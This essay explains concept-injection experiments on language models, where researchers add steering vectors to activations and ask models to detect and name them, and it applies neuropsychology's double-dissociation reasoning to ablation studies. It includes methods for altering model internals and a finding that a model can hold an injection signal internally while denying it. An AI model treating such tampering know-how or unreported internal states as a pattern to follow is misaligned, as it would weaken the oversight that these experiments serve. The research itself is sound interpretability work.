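# Testing whether AI models can detect an internal anomaly without identifying it

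## The two capacities and the concept injection experiment

Concept injection is a method for testing whether an AI language model can report on its own internal activity. A researcher adds an artificial signal to the numbers that the model computes as it reads and writes, then asks the model whether it notices anything. Because the researcher chose the signal, they can check the answer. Jack Lindsey, of the AI company Anthropic, put the first version online in October 2025, and the full account is in Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) counts at least five groups that took up the question within months. Across this work, models report that something is there far more reliably than they report what it is. This pattern alone does not show whether noticing and naming are two capacities or one capacity that researchers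 measure in two ways.

In an example trial, the researcher injects a signal that stands for "bread", then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The model may answer no, answer yes and name bread, or answer yes and wrongly name apple. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that apple was the most common wrong guess in both of the large open models tested.

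The injected signal is an anomaly, meaning a change that an experimenter makes to a model's internal activity and that the input text does not account for. Detection is correctly reporting whether an anomaly is present, and identification is correctly reporting what it represents. If the experimenter injects the concept of bread and the model answers "yes, apple", it detects the anomaly but misidentifies it. If the model answers "no", it fails to detect the anomaly, and identification remains untested because the model has not named a concept. Testing detection also requires trials with no injection, where the correct answer is "no", because a model that answers "yes" on every trial is not detecting anything.

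Both definitions concern what a model reports, but a model can have information that it fails to report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that by default denied any injection. They found a clear detection signal in its intermediate layers that faded in the last few layers. When they gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. So a model that answers "no" may have no information about the injection, or may have some and not report it.

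### Where the signal goes

The models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 62 of them in Gemma 3 27B, the Google model used in much of this research. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

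Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions by reading from the stream at one token and writing to the stream at another. The MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to write that token next. The model adds the chosen token to the text and runs again.

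Layers communicate by adding to the residual stream, so an experimenter can intervene by adding to it too. Anything added stays there unless a later layer removes it, and nothing in the stream marks which part came from outside.

The experimenter first needs a vector for "bread", which is usually computed by subtraction. Lindsey had the model read the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations, the numbers in the residual stream, at the token just before the answer. He then subtracted the average of the activations recorded in the same way for 100 other words. This removes what such requests have in common and leaves roughly what is particular to bread. Researchers call the result a steering vector, since adding it to the stream tends to steer the model's text towards the concept. Lindsey concedes that a vector may carry meanings for the model besides the intended one, in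 which case some wrong names are due to the vector rather than the model.

The injection itself is one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and token position, v is the steering vector, and α is a number that sets the strength. The experimenter replaces h with h′ and lets the remaining layers run as usual.

The choice of injection layer determines how much of the model is left to process the signal. A vector injected late goes almost straight to the logits, and Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, find it unsurprising that a model can write "bread" after a "bread" direction is added. To say whether it detects an anomaly, the model has to work out whether its internal state fits the rest of the context, which takes some further layers. In Lindsey's tests, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through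 the model. Macar and colleagues settled on layer 37 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) settled on the same layer in *Did I See It or Think It?*, which studies models that take images as well as text. The agreement is reassuring, but all of these searches looked for the layer at which the model most often both detects the injection and names the concept. The best layer for either capacity alone could be different.

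The injection strength, α, has a narrow useful range. If α is too low, the model says it detects no injected thought. If it is too high, the concept dominates the answer. After a strong injection of "vegetables", one of Lindsey's models answered the question about injected thoughts by saying that fruits and vegetables are good for it. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and got the best results at 2 and 4. Values of α are not directly comparable across studies. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that the raw vectors in Gemma 3 27B grow about twentyfold in length between layers 21 and 41, so they scaled each injection to the size of the activation it modified. Their α of 0.2 adds a vector one fifth as long as that activation and has no fixed relation to Lindsey's α of 2.

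### Lindsey's experiment

The prompt says that the experimenter is a researcher who studies the internals of language models and can inject "thoughts" into them. It explains that he will inject a thought about a specific word on 50% of trials and that the rest are controls. After a scripted "Ok" from the model, the experimenter asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about. Injection begins just before the words "Trial 1" and continues until the model finishes writing. The vector therefore keeps pushing the model towards the injected word while it names the thought. This problem is known as steering leakage, and any measure of identification has to control for it.

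Lindsey used 50 concepts, including bread, dust, secrecy and xylophones, and ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To succeed, an answer had to be coherent, claim to notice a thought and name the right concept, with the claim coming before the concept word or together with it. An answer that opened with the word failed. An answer also failed if it first denied any injection, then remarked that it had included "amphitheaters" for no reason, and only then claimed to have found the injected thought.

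At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials. On 100 control trials, none of Anthropic's publicly released models reported an injection. Variants whose final stage of training was changed to minimise refusals sometimes reported injections that had not happened. The base models, which had not had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, reported injections on so many control trials that none did better than chance.

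The 20% success rate represents only ten of 50 trials, and it comes from the best of many combinations of layer and injection strength, which inflates it somewhat. No false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Still, the difference between injection and control trials is too large to be luck. Lindsey also checked for yes-bias, a tendency of injection to produce a yes whatever the question, and found that the same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions whose answer is no.

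Two of Lindsey's results bear on the two capacities. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but then wrote that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed", so the concept reached its output without being correctly detected. The reverse happened with random vectors, which represent no known concept. Injected at a much greater strength, they still led the model to claim an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it then gave followed no discernible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model invented the words, but says the detection may still be genuine.

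He set out four criteria that a model's description of its own state must meet to show introspective awareness. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state changed. The state must influence the description internally, so a model that infers its state from its own earlier words does not qualify. Finally, the model must have a metacognitive representation, meaning that it internally registers a fact about its state before reporting that fact, rather than merely turning the state into words.

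Lindsey's own example shows why he wanted the metacognitive criterion. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the next word comes out as "love". The sentence is accurate and grounded, but the model hasn't recognised anything. This is a serious problem for identification, because a push towards a word is enough to make the model name it. It is less of a problem for detection, because a push towards "bread" is not a push towards "yes". Lindsey admits that he has only indirect evidence for the metacognitive criterion, and he thinks the noticing needs explaining, not the naming.

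Others doubt that even the noticing is introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably tell tampering with their internal states from manipulation of their input, and they suggest that success in such tests reflects a generic response to anything odd. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, re-ran existing experiments on a wide range of models and called the evidence "fairly messy", with other factors accounting for much of what looks like introspection. These are serious objections to the word "introspection", but they matter less to the question of whether noticing and naming are separate capacities, because even a generic detector of oddness may or may not share a mechanism with whatever produces the name.

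### One score for two capacities

Lindsey's scoring is poorly suited to testing whether a model can detect an injection without identifying it, because a trial counts only if the model does both. This strict joint score makes sense for his purpose, which was to find convincing cases of introspection. But the score is the share of injections the model detects multiplied by the share of those it names correctly, so models with different abilities can get the same score. A model scores 20% if it detects 60% of injections and correctly names a third of those, or if it detects only 20% but names all of those correctly. Lederman and Mahowald note that Lindsey takes no position on whether correct naming comes from the same mechanism as detection.

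Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues reported detection and identification separately, and the two rates differed widely in one of their models, Qwen3-VL-8B. It claimed an injection on 61% of trials with an injected concept but gave the exact concept word on only 3.3%. It also claimed an injection on 9% of trials with a random vector and on none without an injection. A reader who saw only the 3.3% figure would think the model could barely detect injections.

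A change in a joint score for detecting and naming an injected concept is just as hard to interpret. Gemma 3 27B met the joint criterion on 34.7% of trials when shown a blank grey image, but on only 2.7% when shown a picture of an unrelated object. Detection also fell, from 44.7% to 15.3%. If the model had kept naming the same share of the concepts it detected, the joint score would have fallen only to about 12%, so the picture must have harmed something besides detection. That may not have been naming, because the criterion also fails a trial in which the model says it *sees* the injected concept in the image. The same ambiguity arises when researchers damage part of a model and measure only a combined score.

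Whether noticing and naming are separate capacities matters to people who might rely on such reports. If they are separate and naming is the weak one, a model that invents the content of a thought can still be useful for detecting tampering. Its operator should investigate when it reports tampering and ignore what it says the thought was about. If both depend on one capacity, a wrong name also makes the report of tampering less credible, since it suggests that the underlying signal was faint or corrupt. Outside the laboratory nobody knows the right name, so the operator cannot tell which case applies by checking the model's answer.

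Whether detection is usable also depends on how common tampering is. On the grey image, Gemma 3 27B detected 44.7% of injections and raised 3 false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. If half of all conversations contained an injection, more than 99% of its alarms would be genuine. If one in a thousand did, about one alarm in eight would be genuine.

### What "separable" can mean

The claim that detection and identification are separable can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

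The weakest claim, that the two scores can differ, is beyond dispute. The Qwen3-VL-8B result shows it, and so does an experiment in which Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into the much larger Qwen3-235B. Detection peaked at 53.9% at layer 30, while correct identification peaked at only 13.9% at layer 70. In Llama 3.1 405B, however, both peaked at layer 30. A gap between scores may show only that one task is harder. A listener across a noisy room can tell that somebody is speaking even when the voice is too quiet to make out the words. The listener uses the same ears and the same signal for both tasks, but needs less of that signal to hear a voice than to understand a sentence.

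A stronger claim is that an experimenter can change each capacity without changing the other. Testing this requires an intervention as well as a comparison of scores. Lederman and Mahowald use "dissociable" in nearly this sense, meaning that "one can be impacted without impacting the other", but their wording requires a change in only one direction. A difference in difficulty could be enough to meet this weaker requirement. In the noisy room, turning the speaker down a little makes the words unintelligible while the voice remains audible. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter would also want the opposite case, in which identification survives and detection fails.

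The strongest claim is that detection and identification rely on different mechanisms inside the model, involving largely different components. Macar and colleagues make this claim for Gemma 3 27B, placing the two mechanisms in different layers with only weak overlap.

Testing whether two capacities change independently can't prove whether they rely on different mechanisms. Two mechanisms may lie so close together that every intervention damages both, so the experimenter sees no independent change. A single mechanism can also sometimes produce what looks like independent change in both directions, a problem that researchers studying patients with brain damage faced long before language models existed.

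## What a double dissociation is and what it assumes

A double dissociation is a pair of injuries in which one impairs task A but spares task B, and the other impairs B but spares A. Neuropsychologists, who study the effects of brain damage, use such pairs to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain or mind. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, trace the principle to the physician Bouillaud in 1825 and credit Hans-Lukas Teuber with the first clear working definition, published in 1955.

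### Teuber's argument

Teuber began with the known fact that damage to the temporal lobes on both sides of the brain impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. In *Double Dissociation* (2010), the philosopher Martin Davies separates two questions that this fact leaves open: whether other areas also contribute to visual discrimination, and whether the temporal lobes also do other jobs. To check for other jobs, a researcher can give the same patients a different task, such as telling things apart by touch. If they pass, the result is a single dissociation, in which a lesion impairs one task but spares another.

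Teuber thought this was too weak. Touch might depend on the temporal lobes too and simply withstand the damage better, which he called "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization". The result would then be a resource artefact, meaning that both tasks draw on one shared resource and the task that needs more of it fails first.

Suppose patient A has temporal damage, fails the visual task and passes the touch task, while patient B, with damage somewhere else, fails the touch task and passes the visual one. B's results show that touch does not simply withstand brain damage better than vision, so that is no longer a good explanation of why A can still do the touch task. The best remaining explanation is that A's damaged area serves vision and not touch, and that B's serves touch and not vision.

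This conclusion applies only to the tasks that were tested. Teuber had no evidence on whether temporal damage also affects sound discrimination, so he could not say that the temporal lobes serve only vision. Likewise, a component of a language model might be needed for detecting an injected concept but not for naming it, and also be needed for many unrelated tasks.

Teuber took his caution partly from the psychologist Karl Lashley, who had spent years damaging the brains of trained rats. Lashley (1930) reported in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* that rats lost a learned brightness discrimination only after damage to the visual cortex. Damage anywhere in the cortex weakened a maze habit, however, and equal amounts of damage did equal harm. Destroying the visual cortex abolished the maze habit even in rats that had been blind when they learned the maze, so that area must have contributed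 something other than sight. Rats had serious trouble with a complex maze after losing more than 15% of the cortex, but they could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%.

Teuber concluded that a lesion may have a specific effect that depends on its location and a general effect that depends on its size. The same could be true of ablation, in which a researcher replaces the output of part of a model with an uninformative value. If a model still detects injected concepts but stops naming them after a large part of it is ablated, the ablation may have removed something specific to naming, or it may have made the whole model slightly worse and affected naming more because naming is harder. Ablating parts of equal size elsewhere in the model helps to tell these explanations apart.

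### H.M. and K.F.

The best-known double dissociation comes from two patients with memory problems. In the 1960s most psychologists accepted a serial model of memory, in which information has to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory.

H.M. had severe epilepsy. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that H.M. then had an above-average IQ of 112, but half an hour after lunch he could not remember that he had eaten. On a standard word-pair learning test, he scored zero on the hard pairs and did not improve with practice. His short-term memory was intact. According to Davies, he could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards.

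The serial model easily explains H.M. In this model, long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs and something more, and the surgeon removed that additional part. The model rules out the opposite case, a patient with damaged short-term memory and normal long-term memory.

*The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Warrington and Shallice, 1969) describes such a patient, K.F., who had fractured the left side of his skull in a motorcycle accident eleven years earlier. He could repeat a single spoken digit every time, but he got only 12 of 20 two-digit strings right and 1 of 20 four-digit strings. Yet on the word-pair test that H.M. had failed, K.F. scored 14.5, close to the average of 15.7 for his age group. He learned a list of ten words in seven attempts, while healthy people took nine on average, and he could still recall seven of the words two months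 later. When Elizabeth Warrington first suggested to Tim Shallice that a patient could have this pattern, he told her it was theoretically impossible.

K.F.'s results alone might mean only that repeating digits is more fragile than learning word pairs. H.M.'s results make that unlikely, because he could repeat digits but could not learn the pairs. Together, the results favour a model in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store that K.F. had lost.

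Most of the work on K.F. went into ruling out explanations other than a memory deficit. Warrington and Shallice read him lists and asked him to tap whenever he heard a particular number. He caught all 20, so he was hearing the digits properly. He did no better when he could point to the digits instead of saying them, so difficulty speaking did not explain his errors. He was much better with digits that he saw, getting 19 of 20 two-digit strings right, which is why the title of their paper limits the claim to *auditory verbal* memory. Lesion experiments on language models need similar checks, because a lesion that stops a model from writing "yes" may not have stopped it from detecting an anomaly.

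A natural first guess is that detection and identification follow a serial model, in which a model notices that something is there and then works out what it is. A lesion that abolishes naming but spares detection would fit this guess, just as H.M. fitted the serial model of memory. So do existing results in which models detect far more injections than they can name. A lesion that stops the model from detecting injections but leaves it able to name them, the equivalent of K.F., would be more informative because it would not fit. To look for such a lesion, a researcher needs a way to test naming in a model that answers "no" when asked whether it detects an injection. One way is forced identification, in which the experimenter writes "yes" into the model's answer and lets the model continue from there.

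Psychologists still argue about the memory case, though K.F. is no longer the only such patient. *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients* (Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues, 2025) describes nine patients who had poor spans but could understand and produce single words normally or nearly so. It contrasts them with H.S., who could name only 10 of 20 pictures but repeated 39 of 60 digit lists, against an average of 24 for the nine. Healthy people averaged 55, so H.S.'s span was also impaired, though less severely, and the result is weaker than if it had been normal.

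Three critics replied that there was "no evidence yet" that verbal short-term memory is independent of long-term verbal knowledge. Logie (2026), in *The status and interpretation of neuropsychological evidence*, answered that nobody had denied that such patients use long-term knowledge. A further response, *Both dissociations need to be considered*, points out that a computer model the critics cited imitates the patients with poor spans, but that it is unclear whether it could also imitate H.S. This point applies well beyond memory, because a rival explanation of any double dissociation has to cover both halves, and explaining just one is usually easy.

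### Three assumptions, and whether a trained network meets them

To get from damaged patients to the normal mind, neuropsychologists rely on assumptions that Davies sets out under three heads: modularity, subtractivity and universality.

Modularity means that the mind consists of somewhat independent components. A transformer's architecture divides each layer into attention and an MLP, but nothing in training requires each part to have a single function, and a capacity may be spread over many parts that also do other work. So a researcher who ablates an MLP may not have removed a distinct functional component.

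The method also needs the modules to be physically separate enough to damage one at a time. The psychologist Max Coltheart, whom Davies quotes, accepts that a mind's modules could be so intermingled in the brain that almost any injury would harm them all, and that his field "would get nowhere" if they were. The same could be true of a trained network, so modularity is the least safe assumption to make about one. If detection and identification used different signals carried by the same components, ablating whole components would impair both, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that they were one capacity.

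Subtractivity means that damage removes or impairs components but adds no new ones. This assumption is harder to defend for patients because they have time to change. The published tests of K.F. came eleven years after his accident, and his speech had improved over several of those years. An ablated model's remaining weights, the numbers fixed in training, don't change after the lesion, and the researcher can test the model immediately. Retraining it after the lesion would remove this advantage.

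Fixed weights still leave two complications. First, later layers sometimes compensate for a missing output, which is called self-repair. Davies points out that a workaround that uses only intact components does not violate subtractivity but can still hide a deficit. Second, the researcher replaces the missing output with some other value, and if later layers never normally receive such a value, the lesion may introduce a disturbance as well as remove something.

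Universality is the assumption that all normal people share the same mental architecture, so that findings from H.M. and K.F. can bear on one theory. It is plausible, but the evidence from patients is mixed. *Lesions that do or do not impair digit span*, a study of 816 stroke survivors, found impaired digit spans in 222. Of these, 90% had damage to one or more of five small regions. Yet even the complete loss of one of these regions did not consistently cause a lasting impairment. Possible reasons include differences between people's brains and differences in recovery.

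Identical copies of a language model meet this assumption. A researcher can make a different lesion in each of two copies, knowing that the copies were the same beforehand, and can average the results over hundreds of trials. Neuropsychologists have to be wary of averaging over patients because, as Alfonso Caramazza argued, they cannot assume that any two patients have the same damage.

Universality fails between different models, and it may fail between training stages of one model. Detection and identification peaked at different layers in Qwen3-235B but not in Llama 3.1 405B, and Lindsey's base models could not do what the fully trained versions sometimes did. So a lesion that impairs only detection in Qwen and a lesion that impairs only identification in Llama would be two single dissociations in different systems, not a double dissociation. Using identical copies of one model avoids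 this problem, but the result then applies only to that model, whereas neuropsychologists hope to learn about people in general.

### An argument to the best explanation

Teuber wrote that double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof". Later writers have been more careful. Lawrence Weiskrantz, another neuropsychologist, said that the conclusion does not follow with logical certainty and that "it is a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that".

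Davies argues that neuropsychology has no special rule for inferring separate modules from a double dissociation. Like other scientists, neuropsychologists use inference to the best explanation: they compare the theories that could account for a result and prefer the one that does so best, given everything else they know. The candidates include separate modules, two systems that share most of their parts, and some kinds of single system, including certain artificial neural networks. This view seems right, and it also explains why a counterexample does not make the method worthless. A counterexample adds another possible explanation, and the researcher then has to judge how likely the result would be if that explanation were true.

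Davies expresses the comparison with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. In terms of odds, it comes to this:

odds on two systems after the experiment = likelihood ratio × odds on two systems before it

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the double dissociation is if there are two systems than if there is one. If this ratio is 25 and the odds against two systems were initially 100 to 1, they fall to 4 to 1, so one system is still more likely despite the strong evidence for two.

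The likelihood ratio also depends on how many pairs of lesions the researcher tried. If a single system yields a double dissociation by chance for one pair in a thousand, a researcher who tries a thousand independent pairs has about a 63% chance of finding at least one. Ablation takes little enough compute that this is a real danger, so a pair found by searching needs to be tested again on new trials.

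### Does the site of the lesion matter?

Teuber's definition requires the two patients to have lesions in different places. Most cognitive neuropsychologists now use a definition that requires only opposite patterns of performance. This suits their purpose, which is to learn about the components of the mind, wherever those are in the brain.

Davies uses a toy example to show that knowing the lesion sites can still be useful. He imagines a brain with only two locations, in which a single system has a 0.001 chance of producing a double dissociation. If there are two systems, he assumes they are equally likely to be spread over the whole brain or to have one location each. Spread-out systems also have a 0.001 chance of producing a double dissociation. Systems with their own locations have a 0.1 chance if the two patients' lesions are in different places, and no chance if they are in the same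 place. If the lesion sites are unknown, a double dissociation is 25.5 times as probable with two systems as with one. If the lesions are known to be in different places, it is 50.5 times as probable. The direction of this effect does not depend on the invented numbers.

The gain disappears, however, if the two patients' brains are as likely to have the locations swapped as to share a layout. In that case, Davies finds that the ratio drops back to 25.5 and knowing the lesion sites adds nothing. He considers a swap much less likely than a shared layout in people, and it is impossible between two copies of the same language model. The researcher also always knows where the lesions are in a model, so experiments on a single model can use Teuber's stricter definition and get its full benefit. A researcher who makes the two lesions in different models would first have to show that the models share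 a layout.

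## How one mechanism can produce a double dissociation

A double dissociation can come from one mechanism, even in a single model where the researcher knows exactly what each lesion removed. Psychologists have described several ways this can happen, and some have built networks in which it does. Defining a double dissociation more carefully removes some of their objections to inferring two mechanisms from it, but other objections limit what even a genuine double dissociation can establish.

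### One shared resource

Whether a resource artefact can explain a double dissociation depends on how the two tasks respond to losing the resource they share. Davies, following Tim Shallice, makes two assumptions: damage reduces the resource, and performance never improves as the resource shrinks. Each task then has its own curve of performance against resource. Bates and colleagues describe several shapes for this curve, and the simplest is a straight line, with performance falling in proportion to the loss. This shape is fairly rare in studies of attention and performance, though researchers often assume it. More commonly, losing up to 30% of the resource has almost no effect, and then performance collapses.

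Suppose identification follows the straight line and detection follows the curve that collapses. The scores below are invented, and each is a percentage of the undamaged model's score.

| Resource left | Detection | Identification |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 99 | 75 |
| 50% | 60 | 50 |
| 30% | 10 | 30 |

A lesion that leaves 75% of the resource produces a single dissociation, with detection spared and identification impaired. A lesion that leaves 30% makes identification better than detection. A researcher who only compared the two tasks within each damaged model would report a double dissociation, although the lesions differed only in how much they harmed the same resource.

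Performance is worse on both tasks after the severe lesion, so Shallice's remedy is to compare the two lesions on each task as well. Detection must be reliably better after one lesion, and identification reliably better after the other. Under Davies's assumptions, a single resource can't produce this crossed pattern, because performance on both tasks will be at least as good after whichever lesion leaves more of the resource.

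A single resource can produce an apparent double dissociation even if the spared task must stay within the normal range. Suppose scores of at least 80% count as normal. One lesion leaves detection at 95% and identification at 79%, while another leaves detection at 40% and identification at 81%. Each appears to spare one task and impair the other. But the two-point difference in identification may be noise, and then the lesions differ only in that the second harmed detection more. One resource can explain that if identification drops a little at first and then levels off as damage increases.

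A critic who explains a double dissociation by shared parts needs a further assumption. The critic could assume that detection and identification both use the same two resources, but in different proportions. Partial damage to one resource would then harm detection more, and partial damage to the other would harm identification more. Or the critic could assume that more of a single resource improves one task and worsens the other. Researchers have built networks that work in each of these ways.

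### Lucky lesions

Random damage can also produce a double dissociation by chance. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, trained a small network to turn English nouns into plurals and verbs into past tenses. One layer of 200 hidden units, between input and output, handled all 3,226 word forms, regular and irregular. They then lesioned the trained network 1,065 times, starting from the intact network each time. Every lesion was equally severe, removing a random 3% of the connections. The scores formed skewed bell curves. In the tails, some lesions left regular verbs nearly intact and badly damaged irregular nouns, while others did the reverse.

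Irregular nouns are a weak basis for this claim. The undamaged network got only 20 of the 26 right, so each additional error lowered a lesioned copy's score by five percentage points. A later study by Plunkett and Bandelow, which Davies reports, is better evidence because it also found the effect between regular and irregular verbs, using 122 irregular verbs. They made 13,720 random lesions and counted a score as intact if it was at least 95% of the undamaged network's score, and as impaired if it was 50% or less. By this standard, 126 lesions spared regular verbs and impaired irregular ones, and one lesion did the opposite.

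Two of these lesions picked at random would form a double dissociation about 1.3 times in a million. But 13,720 lesions make about 94 million pairs, and 126 of those pairs qualify, so a researcher who searches them all will find some. Plunkett and Bandelow also argue that a single route makes single dissociations in one direction much more common than in the other, whereas separate routes need not. An ablation study should therefore report how many lesions produced each single dissociation, as well as the best pair.

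Retesting the chosen pair of lesions on new trials guards only against chance variation in the scores. If the dissociation is a fluke of those particular lesions, it will appear again, because the same damage to the same network will keep producing the same deficit. A better check is to make new lesions at the same two sites, for example by ablating a different random half of each component, and to test them on concepts that weren't used to choose the sites.

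Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that many of these double dissociations occur only because the networks are small. In a small network, a single hidden unit can influence an output so strongly that it acts as a module. He compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on a simple task. In the smaller network, one unit's contribution to an output was often larger than the total from all units, because other units' contributions offset it. This was rare in the larger network. As networks grew, the double dissociations became single ones, in which regular items survived more damage than irregular items. He suggests that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before its lesion results are reliable.

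A language model with 27 billion parameters is far larger, but ablating a whole MLP removes a large contribution at once, so the model's size is only limited reassurance.

How surprising a dissociation is also depends on how strongly the two scores are correlated. In a study of neurological patients at a hospital in Rome, Bates and colleagues defined a strong dissociation as a score at least one standard deviation above average on one test and at least one below average on another. If two tests are unrelated, about 6% of patients should meet this definition by chance. Scores for naming objects and naming actions had a correlation of 0.84, and none of 157 patients showed a strong dissociation between them. Two tests of neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space or of the body, had a correlation of only 0.21, and 6 of 145 patients showed one.

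If scores on the two tests are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.84, fewer than one patient in 2,000 should show a strong dissociation by chance, so even one such patient would need explaining. If the tests are only weakly correlated, we should expect a few such patients by chance.

The same reasoning applies to ablation. Before drawing conclusions from one pair of lesions, a researcher can measure detection and identification after many comparable lesions and see how closely the scores are correlated. A weak correlation isn't by itself evidence of separate capacities, because unreliable measurement also weakens correlations. This is a particular problem for identification, because if a model names the right concept on only a few trials in a hundred, its identification score will be noisy and will often diverge from its detection score by chance.

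### Opposite deficits from one network

If lesions at one site reliably harm one task and lesions at another site reliably harm the other, chance is unlikely to explain the pattern. Even so, each site may serve more than one task. The best-known example is a network described by the psychologist David Plaut in 1995 that reads words by converting letters into meanings and meanings into sounds.

According to Bullinaria, the network learned 40 words and used 98 units to represent features of their meanings. The letters activated these features through ten hidden units. Ten "clean-up" units then exchanged activity with the features until the pattern settled into a stable state. Concrete words had more features than abstract words.

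Removing 20% of the connections from the letters to the hidden units severely impaired performance on abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the features to the clean-up units impaired performance on concrete words more. Yet both kinds of word used both sets of connections. Davies explains that the direct path from the letters produces a rough version of a word's meaning, which the clean-up units refine. Concrete words have many related features, so the clean-up units can often recover their meanings even when the rough version is poor. Damage to the direct path therefore affects concrete words less, but damage to the clean-up units affects them more. Abstract words get less help from the clean-up units and depend more on the direct path.

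Real patients show both deficits. A patient known as CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while another, PW, could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Plaut's network produces the same contrast without handling the two kinds of word separately, so the contrast alone doesn't show that the brain handles them separately.

Bullinaria accepts this result and thinks the disagreement is mostly about what to call a "module". This seems right. The two sites in Plaut's network make different contributions, as the lesions show, but it would be a mistake to call one the abstract-word module and the other the concrete-word module. In a language model, one group of layers might produce a rough signal that something is odd, and a later group might refine it. Detection could rely mostly on the rough signal, and identification mostly on the refinement.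 Lesions might then change either capacity with little effect on the other, but it would be wrong to conclude that each had its own mechanism.

In *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network*, Malharin and Magnuson (2023) asked whether a simpler network would behave the same way. Their network had one set of units for a word's form and another for its meaning. The meaning units were connected to one another, but there were no hidden or clean-up units. For the full paper, *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each network, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections.

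Damage to the connections among the meaning units harmed concrete words more in nearly every copy. Damage to the connections from letters to meanings usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the opposite. Malharin and colleagues count this as a double dissociation from damage to a single layer. But they count any difference in error between concrete and abstract words, however small, so random variation could meet their standard. This result therefore adds little to Juola and Plunkett's.

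The reliable difference between the two sets of connections is more interesting, because a division of labour developed in a network with almost no structure to encourage it. The choice of words may have helped, since 60 were concrete and only 20 abstract. A language model has far more structure, so a division of labour inside it would not be surprising.

### Almost everything in common

Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines two tasks that share all of their mechanism except one small part each. Damage to either part stops the task that needs it and leaves the other intact, so the double dissociation can be arbitrarily strong. He compares this to two people, one allergic to prawns and the other to peanuts, whose allergies don't show that people digest the two foods with separate systems.

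In Chater's case, the double dissociation still shows that each task needs something the other doesn't. Davies counts overlapping systems of this kind among the explanations that involve separate modules. But the case also shows that we can't conclude from a double dissociation how much the tasks share.

A language model answers the detection question with "yes" or "no" and the identification question with a noun such as "bread". A lesion that lowered the logit for "yes" and another that lowered the logits for nouns would together produce a double dissociation, even if the model recognised the injected concept in the same way for both tasks. The researcher therefore needs evidence that the lesions affected more than the model's ability to produce the answer words.

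Chater also describes cases in which neither task depends on a part that the other doesn't use. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally use the legs and the right hand. An injured right hand stops a person writing but not picking fruit, because the left hand can take over. Injured legs stop a person picking fruit but not writing, because the person can write sitting down. The double dissociation comes entirely from the substitutes available for each task.

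In concept injection, steering leakage can push the concept word into the answer even if the model hasn't recognised anything. If a lesion destroyed a recognition mechanism shared by detection and identification, detection would fail, but the model might still name the concept because of leakage. This would resemble the case of K.F., the patient whose short-term memory failed while his long-term learning survived. Leakage is probably the most serious rival explanation for that half of a double dissociation, because it comes with the method and doesn't depend on an unusual model or an unlucky lesion.

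Davies quotes an example from Shallice of a system with no distinct parts. Two patients with blind spots in different places can doubly dissociate, because each can see where the other can't. Yet the cells that process neighbouring parts of the visual field form one continuous system. Similarly, a lesion in a language model might affect some concepts and not others. If a researcher tested detection with one set of concepts and identification with another, two such lesions could look like damage to two separate capacities. Using the same concepts for both tasks avoids this problem.

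### Why a third condition helps

The crossed pattern excludes a single resource only if having more of it never makes either task worse. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, built a network that breaks this rule. It draws curves by applying one equation over and over:

xₙ₊₁ = λxₙ(1 − xₙ₋₁)

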